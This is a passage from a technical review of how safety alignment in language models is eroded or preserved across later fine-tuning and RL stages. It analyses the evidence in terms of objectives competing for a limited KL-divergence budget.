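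The experiments confirmed that there are few sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap between a model's weight changes and those directions separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, with one exception. The overlap did not predict harm under LoRA, and the experiments did not test the fourth-power law. If paths do bend in this way, a projection calculated once at the start of training could stop giving protection later. This would favour methods like OGPSA, which remeasures its protected directions during training.

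In this case, successive training stages share the distance, rather than simultaneous rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of safety equals KL(safe ‖ fine-tuned) on safety prompts. A KL limit that the second developer enforces only on mathematics prompts does not control this divergence. The loss of safety is therefore interference, which the second developer may never notice.

Reasoning training similarly weakened safety in Huang and colleagues' experiments. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 models, also finds that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

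Safety gains can survive later training, however. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train four models to carry out tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. After safety training and then helpfulness training, the models kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. The second round used the safety-trained model as its reference, and its training tasks were of the same kind as the safety tests. It therefore limited divergence from the safety-trained model on the kind of task used to test safety, which may be why so much of the gain survived.

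### Experiments that change the limit

If objectives are competing for a tight KL budget, loosening it should improve all of them. A few experiments come close to testing this, but no published study appears to vary a measured KL budget while training for several objectives and tracking each one.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) measures safety and general ability at several values of β. The method rewards a model for confident responses to unlabelled safety prompts, since safe refusals tend to be more confident than harmful answers. With β at 0.01, the model resisted 93.6% of attacks. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 99.1% with no loss of general ability. At 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its score on BBH, a reasoning test, fell by 5.6 points and its coding score by 3.7.

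The tight limit did hold safety back, but loosening it too far harmed the other abilities. If the objectives were competing for a limited distance, loosening the limit should have helped those abilities. General ability had no reward of its own in these runs, so they show how training affects an unrewarded ability and can't show how two trained objectives share a limited distance. *Safety Instincts* also reports β but not the resulting KL.

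Plaut trained for two objectives, safety and helpfulness, with β at 0.05 and 0.1. Across all the training sequences and both values of β, the results lay close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). Training for both objectives at once gave another point on that line. No configuration clearly improved both, so halving β did not ease the trade-off.

Conflict doesn't explain this line well either. The training data included responses that were both safe and helpful, such as gathering information and then offering clear options, and safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). However, 27 models had written those responses, and the four that Plaut trained tended to act at the first opportunity. They may have gathered information and offered options too rarely for DPO to make that strategy common.

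*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses the opposite design, varying the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness while adjusting β to keep the KL near a target of 0.1. This shows how the weights affect the balance between the two objectives at that KL, but not how a larger KL would change it.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains why a KL penalty alone can create a trade-off. Near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer requires extra divergence, which lowers the average return after the penalty is subtracted. In the paper's experiment, penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave nearly the same results as no penalty, so a coefficient of 10 was used to make a difference visible. The objectives competed for distance only when the penalty was much stronger than training needed.

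### What the losing objectives have in common

Objectives with certain features seem more likely to lose, although researchers have measured some of these effects more directly than others.

| Feature | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No reward of its own | Measured | Calibration worsened in all seven models; false answers fell when *TruthRL* penalised them |
| Trained early | Measured, with exceptions | Reasoning training weakened safety, and later safety training weakened reasoning; Plaut's safety gains mostly survived |
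| Low reward spread | Measured in translation, predicted elsewhere | GRPO neglected the reward with the smaller spread |
| Rare in the base model | Predicted | The cost of −ln p nats; Plaut's results are consistent with it |

An objective without a reward changes only through its correlation with the rewarded objectives or through interference from them. It can improve by chance, as coding did in Fu and colleagues' largest Qwen model, but nothing in training corrects a decline. The same is true of an objective trained in an early stage once that stage ends. Mixing some of the objective's data or reward into later stages would address both problems.

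Rare behaviours often have low spread. A yes-or-no behaviour that the base model shows 1% of the time has a standard deviation a fifth as large as that of a behaviour it shows half the time. With equal weights, weak optimisation therefore gives the rare behaviour much less of the divergence. A larger weight can correct this, but making a rare behaviour common still requires moving far from the base model.

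Competition for distance is most plausible when an objective requires a rare behaviour. If Plaut's models gathered information before acting in one task out of 1,000, making them always do so would take 6.9 nats. That could use most of an 8-nat budget, so an objective that needed this change would probably lose to one that the model could satisfy by adjusting a common behaviour.
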